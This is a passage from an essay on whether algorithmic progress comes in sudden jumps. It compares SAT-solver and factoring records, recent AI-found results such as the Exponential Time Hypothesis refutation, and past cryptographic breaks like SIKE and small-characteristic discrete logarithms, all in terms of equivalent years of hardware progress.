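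| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| MiniSat | 2008 | 84 | 178 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

Satz, a backtracking solver without clause learning, solved only 9 formulas on the 2019 computer, while GRASP, which has clause learning, solved 73 on the 1999 computer. This suggests that 20 years of better hardware can't make up for the lack of clause learning, so the jump from clause learning would be at least twice AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

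Satz and GRASP differ in many other ways, though. Solvers written by Donald Knuth give a cleaner comparison, because Knuth programmed methods from several periods in a uniform style. On the 2019 computer, Knuth's backtracking solver solved 4 formulas and the clause-learning one solved 98. Adding a preprocessor, which simplifies a formula before the search starts, raised these counts to 45 and 104. With the preprocessor, the clause-learning solver solved 31 formulas on the 1999 computer, fewer than the backtracking solver's 45 on the 2019 computer. In this comparison, 20 years of hardware progress more than made up for the lack of clause learning. However, preprocessing this strong dates from about 2005, so nobody could have used it in 1996.

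The choice of formulas also favours clause learning. They come from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and the people who assembled the set picked them by how hard they were for solvers of that time, nearly all of which learned clauses. A formula that only a backtracking solver could handle had little chance of being included. The formulas of 1996 were smaller, and clause learning probably helped less on them. Fichte and colleagues rejected the test set from 1992 and 1993 because Glucose now solves almost all of it in under a second per formula, but those formulas would be a better guide to what GRASP's first users gained.

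Chaff's advantage over GRASP depends on which formulas one chooses. Chaff's developers reported that it was 10 to 100 times faster than GRASP and other solvers on difficult formulas, which equals 7 to 13 years of hardware progress if hardware doubles in speed every two years. But in the table GRASP beats zChaff on both computers, by 73 to 48 on the old one. Fichte and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps zChaff was much faster on the large verification formulas that its developers cared about and no better on a broader mix. Whatever the reason, only users with the right formulas would have seen a jump of ten years.

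The contest ran three old solvers (GRASP, zChaff and siege) on the new computer and three new solvers (Glucose, CaDiCaL and MapleSat19) on the old one. The new solvers solved an average of 94 formulas and the old solvers 80. Fichte and colleagues also counted the formulas that at least one solver in a group could solve, and the total was 124 for both groups. They concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

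Old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 formulas, and new solvers on the new computer solved an average of 191. New software alone added 41 formulas and new hardware alone added 27, but together they added 138, so about half of the improvement required both. This share is rough, because the last few formulas can be far harder than the first hundred. Christiano's third component of progress in chess, software better adapted to bigger computers, seems to be large in SAT solving as well. The clearest example is MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition and came first on the new computer, but solved 29 fewer formulas than Glucose on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its data structures and its strong tuning for modern hardware are part of the reason.

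### Solvers since 2019

The 200 formulas are now too easy to measure progress. MiniSat solved 178 of them on the 2019 computer, leaving only 22, so the small differences between later solvers are weak evidence of how fast the field moved after 2008. Most winners of the yearly SAT competition since 2020 have been versions of CaDiCaL or its close relative Kissat. They still learn clauses, but with better preprocessing, restarts, and rules for choosing guesses and deleting useless learned clauses. This period looks much more like Christiano's slow accumulation of little tricks than the 1990s did.

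In September 2025, Nvidia researchers described SATLUTION, a system in which language-model agents rewrite whole solvers, test them for correctness and speed, and keep the changes that help. The agents started from solvers entered in the 2024 competition and produced solvers that beat the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition on that year's formulas. They therefore improved the solvers more than human designers did in a year. The new solvers still use clause learning.

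### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls

Practical solvers have no useful guarantee on running time, because someone can always write a formula that they can't solve in a reasonable time. Theorists instead ask how many steps are enough to solve every formula with *n* variables, usually for 3-SAT, in which each clause has at most three parts. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer that needs about 1.618ⁿ. By 2026, the best proven figure for an algorithm that doesn't use randomness was about 1.328ⁿ. For 100 variables, these come to about 10³⁰, 8 × 10²⁰ and 2 × 10¹² steps.

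In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured a limit to this kind of progress. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δ*n*) steps on the worst formulas, for some fixed δ above zero. If the hypothesis is true, researchers might keep lowering the constant in the exponent, but not below δ. Hundreds of papers use the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard.

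On October 26, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had refuted it, one of several algorithmic discoveries AI made that autumn. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (word fragments). OpenAI's model independently reached a similar result. Both algorithms also count a formula's solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists.

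Both companies had their proofs checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical deductions. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean version covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but this bound still refutes the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, a longtime sceptic of the hypothesis, are also organising a review by human experts. In late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass added another argument against the hypothesis, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*.

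For general formulas, both running times have the form 2 to the power *C* × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*), where *C* is a constant. The factor that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed positive δ. But it shrinks extremely slowly, because it depends on the square root of a logarithm.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) uses an example with three switches and two rules to explain one of OpenAI's two methods. The rules are that switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and that switch 2 or switch 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because both rules involve switch 2, one can't count the solutions for each rule's switches separately and multiply, which would be far quicker for large formulas.

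The method therefore introduces a dial, *T*. In the second rule only, it replaces switch 2 with a blend, (1 − *T*) times switch 2 plus *T* times switch 3. Setting the dial to 0 gives the original problem. Setting it to 1 leaves only switch 3 in the second rule, and the problem splits into a part with three solutions and a part with one, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. In between, the total follows the straight line 5 − 2*T*. Anyone who knows that the total at 1 is 3 and the slope is −2 can therefore work back to the original answer, 5.

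Large formulas need curves instead of lines, and many dial positions at which the problem splits. The splits usually aren't clean, so groups of switches also have to share summaries, such as how many switches in a group are on. The algorithm must then go through every combination of summary values. The hard part of the proof is keeping the total running time below 2ⁿ.

Anthropic's method turns the count into a calculation on a network of *K* linked tables, which it simplifies in stages. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) shows why the method needs enormous inputs. Each extra stage divides the exponent by about 1.4 but at least squares the number of tables, so halving the exponent takes two stages and raises *K* to at least the fourth power. For formulas with few clauses per variable, the original version needs at least *K*⁹ clauses to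 use *K* tables.

### Where the new algorithms start to win

A news report, Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, says that by Anthropic's own analysis its algorithm beats brute force only above 10^10,000 variables. Anthropic's paper gives a different figure, which Majdoddin quotes. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the bound beats trying every setting above 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ clauses, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸. The press figure is closer to Majdoddin's result for a tougher comparison, with the best existing algorithms instead of brute force:

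| Algorithm | Formulas | Has to beat | Crossover size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | one clause per variable | brute force | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ clauses (about 10²⁴⁰⁸) |
| Anthropic | one clause per variable | best known | 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses (about 10^10,192) |
| Anthropic, improved by Majdoddin | one clause per variable | best known | about 2⁴²⁰ clauses (about 10¹²⁶) |
| Anthropic | any 3-SAT formula | best known | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables |
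| Anthropic, improved by Majdoddin | any 3-SAT formula | best known | 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables |

Majdoddin's figures leave out smaller terms in the running time, so the true crossover sizes are at least this large. OpenAI's algorithm needs even larger inputs. Dias and Lima traced the constants through its sharpest proof and found that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees no gain over brute force until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could write down a formula of any size in the table, which makes these galactic algorithms.

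Majdoddin, working with Claude models, posted the lower crossover sizes within days of the announcement. The exponent for formulas with one clause per variable fell from 33,858 to about 420. But Majdoddin also proved that, in a simplified model of the running time, better constants cannot make this kind of algorithm help with general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The proof covers a class that includes Anthropic's method and every known variant, so a usable algorithm needs a new kind of step.

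Even a much better growth rate might not help in practice. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) points to a weaker hypothesis that remains plausible, under which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. Suppose someone refuted that too, with an algorithm that takes exactly 2^(*n*^0.9) steps. It would overtake the best older bound, 1.328ⁿ, at about 7,600 variables, where both methods take around 2³¹⁰⁰ steps. With the older bound, a very large computation of 2⁶⁰ steps guarantees an answer only up to about 147 variables. A new worst-case algorithm has to be faster near that size for its guarantee to be useful in practice.

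The refutation counts against Christiano's claim about timing, because it came about three decades after chip designers started paying for better solvers. But it fits his view that big jumps are rare at input sizes people can run, because it has so far delivered no gain at those sizes. The late date and the lack of gain are probably connected. People who sell and use solvers test every promising idea on real formulas, so after decades of work, most of the large improvements left to find may be ones that such tests can't reveal.

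Williams told AFP that the discovery is "still a theoretical result" but could make computing much more efficient in many settings (AFP, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). Impagliazzo expects it to affect almost no one outside the field immediately.

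## Factoring large numbers

The date when factoring became valuable is much clearer than it is for SAT solving, in which chip designers' interest grew over several years. Factoring a whole number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, as 3 and 5 give 15. Until the 1970s, this mostly interested number theorists and hobbyists. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA, an encryption system that anyone who can factor large enough numbers can break.

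An RSA user multiplies two secret primes and publishes the product, *N*, as part of a public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires knowing the primes. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer.

The 1977 date is approximate. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at a British intelligence agency, had found an equivalent system in 1973, but the agency kept it secret. Wide commercial use came only with the web in the 1990s. Efforts to factor large numbers are easy to document from 1991, when the RSA inventors' company published a list of numbers and offered cash prizes for factoring them, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* Cook notes in *New RSA number factored* that the numbers'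 names are confusing because some count decimal digits and others count bits. RSA-260 has 260 digits, while RSA-896 has 896 bits, or 270 digits.

More than 70% of whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5 (Bernstein, 2006, *Integer factorization*), so finding one factor of most numbers is trivial and doesn't test a factoring method. The hard numbers are products of two large primes of similar length, which is why RSA uses them. Records for these numbers are therefore the right measure of progress.

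### How a sieve finds the factors

The obvious way to factor *N* is to divide it by each prime up to its square root. For a 129-digit number, that would mean trying primes with up to 65 digits. The fastest methods for hard numbers instead look for two squares, *a*² and *b*², that differ by a multiple of *N*. Since *a*² − *b*² equals (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*), the two primes in *N* must both divide this product. If one prime divides *a* − *b* and the other divides *a* + *b*, the greatest common divisor of *a* − *b* and *N* is one of the primes. Euclid's ancient algorithm finds greatest common divisors quickly, even for very large numbers.

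The quadratic sieve would factor 1,649 like this:

1. Take whole numbers just above the square root of 1,649, which is about 40.6. Square each one and subtract 1,649. This gives 32 from 41, 115 from 42 and 200 from 43.
2. Keep the results that have only small prime factors. With a limit of 5, the program keeps 32 = 2⁵ and 200 = 2³ × 5², and discards 115 = 5 × 23.
3. Find kept results whose product is a square, which means that every prime appears an even number of times. Here 32 × 200 = 2⁸ × 5² = 80².
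4. Multiply the matching starting numbers. 41 × 43 = 1,763, which leaves a remainder of 114 after division by 1,649. So 114² and 80² must differ by a multiple of 1,649, and they do, by 6,596 = 4 × 1,649.
5. Find the greatest common divisor of 114 − 80 = 34 and 1,649. It is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

Numbers with only small prime factors are called smooth, and for a large *N* they are very rare. A program might have to examine trillions of candidates, and dividing each by every small prime would take far too long. The sieve avoids most of this work. In the example, 5 divides the results from 42 and 43, so it also divides those from 47 and 48, 52 and 53, and so on. The program can mark every fifth entry from each starting point without dividing anything. It does the same for the other small primes, then keeps the entries with enough marks.

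For step 3, the program builds a matrix showing which primes appear an odd number of times in each result. Once it has more results than primes, it can always use linear algebra to find a combination in which every prime appears an even number of times. About half of these combinations are useless because both prime factors of the large number divide the same bracket, so the program tries several.

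Sieving usually takes the most computation. In 2020, an international team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that sieving took 2,450 core-years and the matrix step took 250, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year.

### From continued fractions to the number field sieve

Maurice Kraitchik was combining results to make squares in the 1920s, and in 1931 D. H. Lehmer and R. E. Powers proposed getting the results from continued fractions, a way of approximating square roots. Michael Morrison and John Brillhart made this practical on a computer. They factored the 39-digit number 2¹²⁸ + 1 in 1970 and published the method in 1975. In a survey, Arjen Lenstra calls the general strategy, which the later sieves also use, the Morrison–Brillhart approach. Continued fractions supply results that are fairly small, and so more likely to be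 smooth, but the results follow no regular pattern, so the program has to test each one by division.

In 1981 Carl Pomerance proposed the quadratic sieve, which accepts slightly larger results in exchange for the regular pattern that makes sieving possible.

Hendrik Lenstra's elliptic curve method followed in 1985. Its running time depends mainly on the size of the smallest prime factor, so it can find a 30-digit factor of a number far too long for any sieve to factor. It was a major advance for factoring numbers in general, but it is no better than the quadratic sieve on RSA numbers, which have no small factors.

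John Pollard proposed the number field sieve in 1988. At first it worked only on numbers of a special form, such as 2⁵¹² + 1, but other mathematicians extended it to all numbers over the next few years. It looks for smooth numbers simultaneously in the ordinary whole numbers and in a number system that also contains a root of a polynomial chosen to suit *N*. For a 250-digit *N*, the quadratic sieve has to find smooth numbers among candidates of at least about 125 digits. The number field sieve can work with much smaller candidates, which are smooth far more often. But it does more work for each candidate, so it is slower when *N* is small.

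Three of these four methods appeared after 1977, when factoring was already valuable. The dates alone seem to count against Christiano's claim that people find breakthroughs before they matter, but the case depends on how much each method improved on earlier ones for numbers of the sizes people could then factor.

### Growth rates and the forecast for RSA-129

Number theorists describe the running time of factoring methods with a function called L-notation:

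L_N[*a*, *c*] = exp(*c* × (ln *N*)^*a* × (ln ln *N*)^(1 − *a*))

Here ln is the natural logarithm and exp is its inverse. With *a* = 1, the formula becomes *N*^*c*, which is exponential in the number of digits and hopelessly slow for large numbers. With *a* = 0, it becomes (ln *N*)^*c*, a fixed power of the number of digits, which would make factoring easy. So *a* measures where a method falls between these two extremes, and it matters more than *c* when *N* is very large.

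The quadratic sieve takes about L_N[1/2, 1] steps, and the number field sieve about L_N[1/3, 1.923]. Both figures leave out lower-order terms and depend on the assumption that the candidates are smooth as often as random numbers of the same size, which fits experience but which nobody had proved.

The formula helps explain why one forecast failed. In August 1977 Martin Gardner introduced RSA to the public in *Scientific American*. His article included a message encrypted using a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129, and a $100 prize for decrypting it. Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about this size would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored RSA-129 with the quadratic sieve between September 1993 and April 1994, according to *Integer factorization records*.

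Most of that apparent jump came from a mistake in the forecast. The RSA inventors' 1978 paper gives a running time of about exp(√(ln *N* × ln ln *N*)) steps for the fastest method they knew, an unpublished one by Richard Schroeppel. This is L_N[1/2, 1], the same growth rate as the quadratic sieve. For 129 digits it gives 7 × 10¹⁷ steps, or about 23,000 years at a million steps a second. The volunteers used roughly 5,000 MIPS-years, where one MIPS-year is a year's work at a million instructions a second. A step isn't the same as an instruction, so the figures needn't match exactly, but they are within a factor of five. The paper's forecast was therefore about right. The volunteers needed far less time because by 1994 they had faster computers and could connect many of them over the internet.

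So the growth rate behind the records of the 1980s was known on paper almost as soon as RSA was. Nobody had yet made full use of it, though, and the quadratic sieve could have caused a jump when people did. The largest hard number anyone had factored had 45 digits in 1974 and 71 in 1984. At the quadratic sieve's growth rate, the 71-digit number takes about 1,000 times as many steps as the 45-digit one. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, a decade accounts for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 30 came from some mixture of better methods and the Cray supercomputer that a team at Sandia National Laboratories used for the 71-digit number. That equals about ten more years of hardware progress, which makes this the best candidate for a discontinuity in the factoring record after 1977. But because it includes any gain from the Cray, it is only an upper limit on what the new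 method contributed, and we can't tell from two records ten years apart whether the gain came all at once.

### A new growth rate without a jump

The number field sieve is a better test, because its records are closer together. The table applies the two formulas to five numbers from the RSA challenge:

| Digits | Factored | Quadratic sieve (steps) | Number field sieve (steps) | Gain from the number field sieve |
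|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1991 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.35× |
| 130 | 1996 | 8.7 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3× |
| 155 | 1999 | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 4× |
| 200 | 2005 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 30× |
| 250 | 2020 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 × 10²³ | 270× |

The newer method is about three times slower than the older one at 100 digits, about even with it at 130, and about 270 times faster at 250. Setting the two formulas equal gives ln *N* / ln ln *N* = *c*⁶, where *c* is 1.923, so the crossover is at about 124 digits.

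Pollard proposed the number field sieve in 1988, the same year that Arjen Lenstra and Mark Manasse became the first to factor a hard 100-digit number, using the quadratic sieve. At that time, the largest numbers people could factor were still too small for the number field sieve to be faster. In 1994 the volunteers who factored RSA-129 still chose the quadratic sieve. In 1996 a team used the number field sieve to factor the next challenge number, RSA-130.

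That team needed about 1,000 MIPS-years, a fifth of what RSA-129 had taken, even though its number was slightly larger. The crossover size was therefore probably a little below 124 digits, and the RSA-129 volunteers might have done better with the newer method. But a fivefold gain equals less than five years of hardware progress, about half of what AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. The newer method's advantage then grew as people factored larger numbers. By the formula, it rose from 1.3 times in 1996 to 270 times in 2020, or about 25% a year.

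This closely matches the first of the two hypothetical histories of sorting, in which people switch to the new method at about the size where it becomes faster. RSA had made factoring valuable 11 years before the number field sieve, but the sieve still arrived before people were factoring numbers large enough for it to be useful. Christiano's claim holds here only if "before they mattered" refers to the problem size in use, and he did say that performance should be measured at sizes people can run.

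If nobody had found the number field sieve until 2020, the quadratic sieve could have factored numbers of about 211 digits by then. This assumes the same number of steps as the formula gives for factoring RSA-250 with the number field sieve. At 211 digits, the number field sieve is about 48 times faster, which equals 11 years of hardware progress. So even a three-decade delay would have produced a jump only just above the ten-year threshold. The 270-fold figure for 250 digits would overstate the jump, because nobody would have been factoring numbers that large.

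People are still improving the older method, the quadratic sieve. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* (2026) runs it entirely on graphics processors (GPUs) and reports state-of-the-art performance for numbers of around 100 digits, which are below the size at which the number field sieve becomes faster. On July 14, 2026, it factored RSA-155, apparently the largest number ever factored with the quadratic sieve. A team had factored RSA-155 with the number field sieve 27 years earlier.

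### Records from 2019 to 2026

In December 2019, researchers from France and the United States factored RSA-240, using the number field sieve and about 1,000 core-years of computing. Better algorithms helped, as did faster machines. According to *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys*, the work took much less computing power than earlier records or Moore's law had suggested. But the algorithmic gain came from many refinements to the number field sieve, which was then three decades old.

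The same team factored RSA-250 two months later, using tens of thousands of machines and 2,700 core-years (*New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020)). Going from 240 to 250 digits therefore multiplied the computing time by 2.7, close to the formula's 2.65. With the algorithm and hardware held roughly constant, the leading term predicts the computing time for a slightly larger number very well.

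RSA-250 remained the record for six and a half years, until Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on September 3, 2026. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, told Scientific American that one would expect RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250.

Lu factored RSA-260 with an existing algorithm. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) describes an optimised version of the free program behind the RSA-240 and RSA-250 records, with the heavy parts moved to GPUs. The sieving produced 13.85 billion results, of which 8.3 billion were distinct, and the final matrix had about 656 million rows. The main calculation took about two weeks. In total, the work used about 4,900 GPU-days: 3,813 for sieving, 643 for choosing a good polynomial and 467 for the matrix. Lu values the GPU time at about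 $414,000 and estimates that sieving cost about a tenth as much as it would have with the best previously public methods.

A tenfold saving equals six or seven years of hardware progress, which is about how long it had been since RSA-250 was factored. Part of the saving is due to the GPUs themselves. So Lu brought the record roughly back to trend, as one would expect from clearing a backlog of engineering work. Powerful GPUs had been available for years, but someone had to rewrite a large and complicated program for them. Devin, Cognition's AI coding agent, helped Lu write and optimise the GPU code, tune the parameters and organise the computation.

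Later the same month, Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored the 270-digit RSA-896 with Claude, according to Infobae's *Rumores de un avance clave de la Inteligencia Artificial en criptografía* (2026). By the formula, factoring it takes about 2.6 times as many steps as factoring RSA-260. It is the largest RSA challenge number that anyone has publicly factored.

Ordinary RSA keys are still far from being factored. A standard 2,048-bit key has 617 digits, and by the formula, factoring it would take about 35 billion times as many steps as factoring RSA-896. Closing that gap would take about 70 years of hardware progress. No published method comes close to making such keys practical to factor, and one that did so today would be the kind of jump that Christiano considers rare, on a problem that people care about a great deal.

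Some attackers can avoid factoring. RSA also produces digital signatures, and most systems add padding, a fixed or random pattern, to the data before signing it. In 2026 researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria described an attack on keys that sign unpadded data. Attackers must first obtain signatures on billions of values of their choice. For a 1,024-bit key, the attack then takes about 2⁶⁵ operations, compared with 2⁸⁰ for factoring the key, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*. For a 2,048-bit key, the figures are 2⁹⁰ and 2¹¹².

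An attacker with only the public key needs 2⁸⁰ operations, while one who also has long access to a device or service that uses the secret key needs 2⁶⁵. The saving of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000 times, equals 30 years of hardware progress and is larger than any single step in the history of factoring itself. But the two attackers face different tasks, and many services would block as many queries as the second attacker needs.

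*Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind later extended the attack to some padded signatures. They also found a way to factor many keys of the same length together that reduces the average computation for each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of 30, equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress. However, 1,024-bit keys are obsolete, and they are larger than any RSA challenge number publicly factored. The gain therefore applies to numbers larger than those being factored in practice, as the number field sieve's did in 1988.

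### Proofs that catch up with practice

The estimated running time of the number field sieve depends on an assumption about how often smooth numbers turn up. In 1992 Hendrik Lenstra and Pomerance proved a running time bound of L_N[1/2, 1] for a different, randomized algorithm without any such assumption. That bound is the same as the estimate for the quadratic sieve. Since then, the best practical method has been much faster than any method with a proven running time.

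On November 25, 2026, Google published a 54-page paper that may close much of this gap. It is the work of Cogentic, a system of AI agents based on Gemini 4. Some agents look for proofs, others look for mistakes in them, and the system saves the surviving results for later rounds. The paper presents a proof that the expected running time is L_N[1/3, 105], according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026). The algorithm still makes random choices, so its running time varies, but its answer is always correct. Google says Cogentic produced the argument and a Lean version with no human help after the initial prompt. But it did not release the Lean files with the paper, and outside experts still have to examine the proof.

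The new bound has the same *a* as the number field sieve but a far larger *c*. By the same rule for the crossover size, it falls below the 1992 bound when ln *N* / ln ln *N* reaches 105⁶, or about 1.3 trillion, which means *N* has about 18 trillion digits. A number that long would fit on a large hard disk, but at that size both bounds allow a number of steps with about 16 million digits, more than any computer could carry out.

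For numbers with fewer than about 13,700 digits, the new algorithm's guarantee is weaker than that of trial division, the simplest method. Trial division of a 617-digit number, which means dividing by everything up to its square root, takes about 10³⁰⁸ steps, while the new guarantee is about 10¹⁹²⁰. The algorithm may run much faster than that, since the guarantee is only an upper limit, but Exame reports no practical comparison with existing methods.

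A month earlier, in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (2026), Rudich and Rousseau had applied the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to factoring algorithms that make no random choices. The best proven algorithm of this kind had taken about *N*^(1/5) steps, or 10⁵⁰ for a 250-digit number. They proved that the exponent can be made as small as one likes. For any positive whole number *k*, their algorithm factors an *n*-bit number in at most *C* × 2^(*n*/*k*) steps, where *C* depends on *k*. It finds factors by counting the divisors that begin with given binary digits, using the counting method behind the new SAT algorithms.

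Claude Opus 5.5 produced the ideas and a Lean proof of about 35,000 lines, and Rudich and Rousseau posted the result less than 24 hours after the SAT papers appeared. AI can evidently extend a theoretical breakthrough to a related problem within a day. But the counting method is useful for SAT only on formulas too large to write down, and there is no sign that it does better for factoring. Its guaranteed running time, *N* to a shrinking power, is also weaker than the 1992 bound, which allows random choices.

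Both results arrived almost half a century after factoring became valuable. If Cogentic's proof is right, both greatly improve a bound that had stood for years. They fit an exception that Christiano allowed, because an older algorithm already worked well in practice and only the guarantee is new. A user who needed the guarantee would consider them enormous progress, but people who factor RSA numbers don't need it because they can check an answer with a single multiplication.

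## Cryptographic schemes broken by a single result

RSA has weakened gradually over almost 50 years, and its users have kept it secure by choosing longer keys. A few other schemes seemed safe for years and then were broken within days or months. Christiano said he knew very few examples of a sudden and enormous gain on a problem that people already cared about, and these schemes are the most likely place to find one.

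Several of these schemes were candidates to replace RSA. A large quantum computer could quickly factor the numbers RSA relies on, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for schemes that would resist such a computer. It received 69 submissions in 2017 and invited everyone to attack them. Fifteen remained by 2020. In 2022 researchers broke two of them, Rainbow and SIKE, with ordinary computers.

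### SIKE

SIKE, which grew out of a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo, lets two people, Alice and Bob, agree on a secret key even if others read their messages. An elliptic curve is the set of points that satisfy an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *x*, and an isogeny is a map from one curve to another that preserves a way of adding points. Alice and Bob each start from a public curve, follow a long secret series of isogenies and publish the curve where they end up. In SIKEp434, the smallest version in the competition, Bob's series has 137 steps with about three choices at each, so there are roughly 2 × 10⁶⁵ possible routes.

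Alice and Bob also have to publish where their secret maps send certain known points, because otherwise they couldn't arrive at the same key. Castryck and Decru's *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* combined those points with a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997. The attacker guesses one of Bob's steps, glues two elliptic curves into a single two-dimensional object, and follows a chain of maps from it. By Kani's theorem, the object at the end of the chain splits back into two curves if the guess was right, and it almost never splits otherwise. The attacker can therefore find the route a step or two at a time, which takes a few hundred tests instead of 10⁶⁵.

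The attack by Castryck and Decru (2023) broke SIKEp434 in about 62 minutes on one processor core, and the largest version in under 21 hours. In their conference presentation, they said the best earlier general attack took about the fourth root of *p* steps, where *p* is the prime number that sets the size of the scheme. For SIKEp434, that is about 2¹⁰⁸ steps. Even if each step took a single cycle of a 3 GHz processor, which greatly understates the old attack's running time, the new attack would be about 4 × 10¹⁹ times faster, equivalent to 130 years of hardware progress. That is close to the factor of 10²⁰ that the commenter who started the argument with Christiano had talked about single papers saving.

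But Christiano wanted gains measured at sizes people can run, and nobody could run the old attack on SIKEp434, because defenders choose key sizes that put known attacks out of reach. Microsoft had also published two smaller puzzles, with 182-bit and 217-bit primes, and offered $50,000 for solving the larger one (Sutherland 2022, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*). Castryck and Decru solved them in about four and six minutes. On the same generous assumption, the gain is about 70-fold on the smaller puzzle and 20,000-fold on the larger, equivalent to 12 and 29 years of hardware progress. These gains are much smaller than the one on SIKEp434, but both exceed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

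By 2022 the problem was 11 years old and had been in NIST's competition for five years. Few people were equipped to find the attack. The cryptographer Jonathan Katz suspected that fewer than 50 people in the world understood both the mathematics and the cryptography involved (StatNano, 2022). But just before posting their paper, Castryck and Decru learned that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were pursuing related ideas, which led to *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. Other researchers had already used the extra points to attack lopsided versions of the scheme, in which Alice's and Bob's routes differ greatly in length. Specialists therefore had reason to distrust the extra points, although Dustin Moody, one of the mathematicians leading NIST's process, told Quanta Magazine (2022) that the attack "came out of the blue".

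Nobody relied on SIKE alone. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on real web connections in 2019, but only in combination with an older method. NIST had moved it to a fourth round of review on July 5, 2022, less than four weeks before the break. In that sense the breakthrough came before the problem mattered, as Christiano would expect. But it came in time because NIST subjects schemes to years of attacks before anyone depends on them. Without that delay, people might have been using SIKE widely by 2022.

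### Discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic

The discrete logarithm problem is older and better known than the previous case. It asks which power of a known number gives a known result, in arithmetic that wraps around. For example, 2 to what power leaves a remainder of 9 after division by 11? The answer is 6, because 2⁶ = 64 = 5 × 11 + 9. With large numbers, raising to a power is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to reverse it on an ordinary computer. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman used this difference to build the first published method for agreeing on a secret key.

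The same problem exists in fields of small characteristic, which are finite fields made of polynomials whose coefficients wrap around at a small prime such as 2 or 3. Engineers took an early interest in these fields because they suited simple hardware. In 1984 Don Coppersmith found a much faster way to compute logarithms in them. In the L-notation that describes factoring methods, his method lowered *a* from 1/2 to 1/3, where it stayed for 29 years.

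Like a factoring sieve, these methods collect relations among small building blocks, here polynomials of low degree. Each relation needs two polynomials that both break up completely into such blocks, and most candidates fail. In February 2013 Antoine Joux described a way to start from a polynomial that always breaks up. If coefficients wrap around at 3, for example, *x*³ − *x* equals *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2). Replacing *x* with suitable fractions produces many other polynomials that break up completely, so only the second polynomial in each relation has to do so by chance. Joux's method reduced *a* to 1/4. Faruk Göloğlu, Robert Granger, Gary McGuire and Jens Zumbrägel independently published a closely related method the same month. In June, Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Joux and Emmanuel Thomé reduced the running time to quasi-polynomial, roughly *n* to the power log *n* for a field of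 *n* bits. For large enough fields, this is faster than any method with a fixed *a* above zero.

The table shows some of the record computations. Fields of a special form have extra symmetries that speed up the new methods:

| Date | Field size (bits) | Special form | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 923 | no | about 900,000 |
| February 2013 | 1,778 | yes | about 220 |
| March 2013 | 4,080 | yes | about 14,000 |
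| May 2013 | 6,168 | yes | about 550 |
| January 2014 | 1,303 | no | under 1,000 |
| January 2014 | 4,404 | no | about 52,000 |
| January 2014 | 9,234 | yes | about 400,000 |

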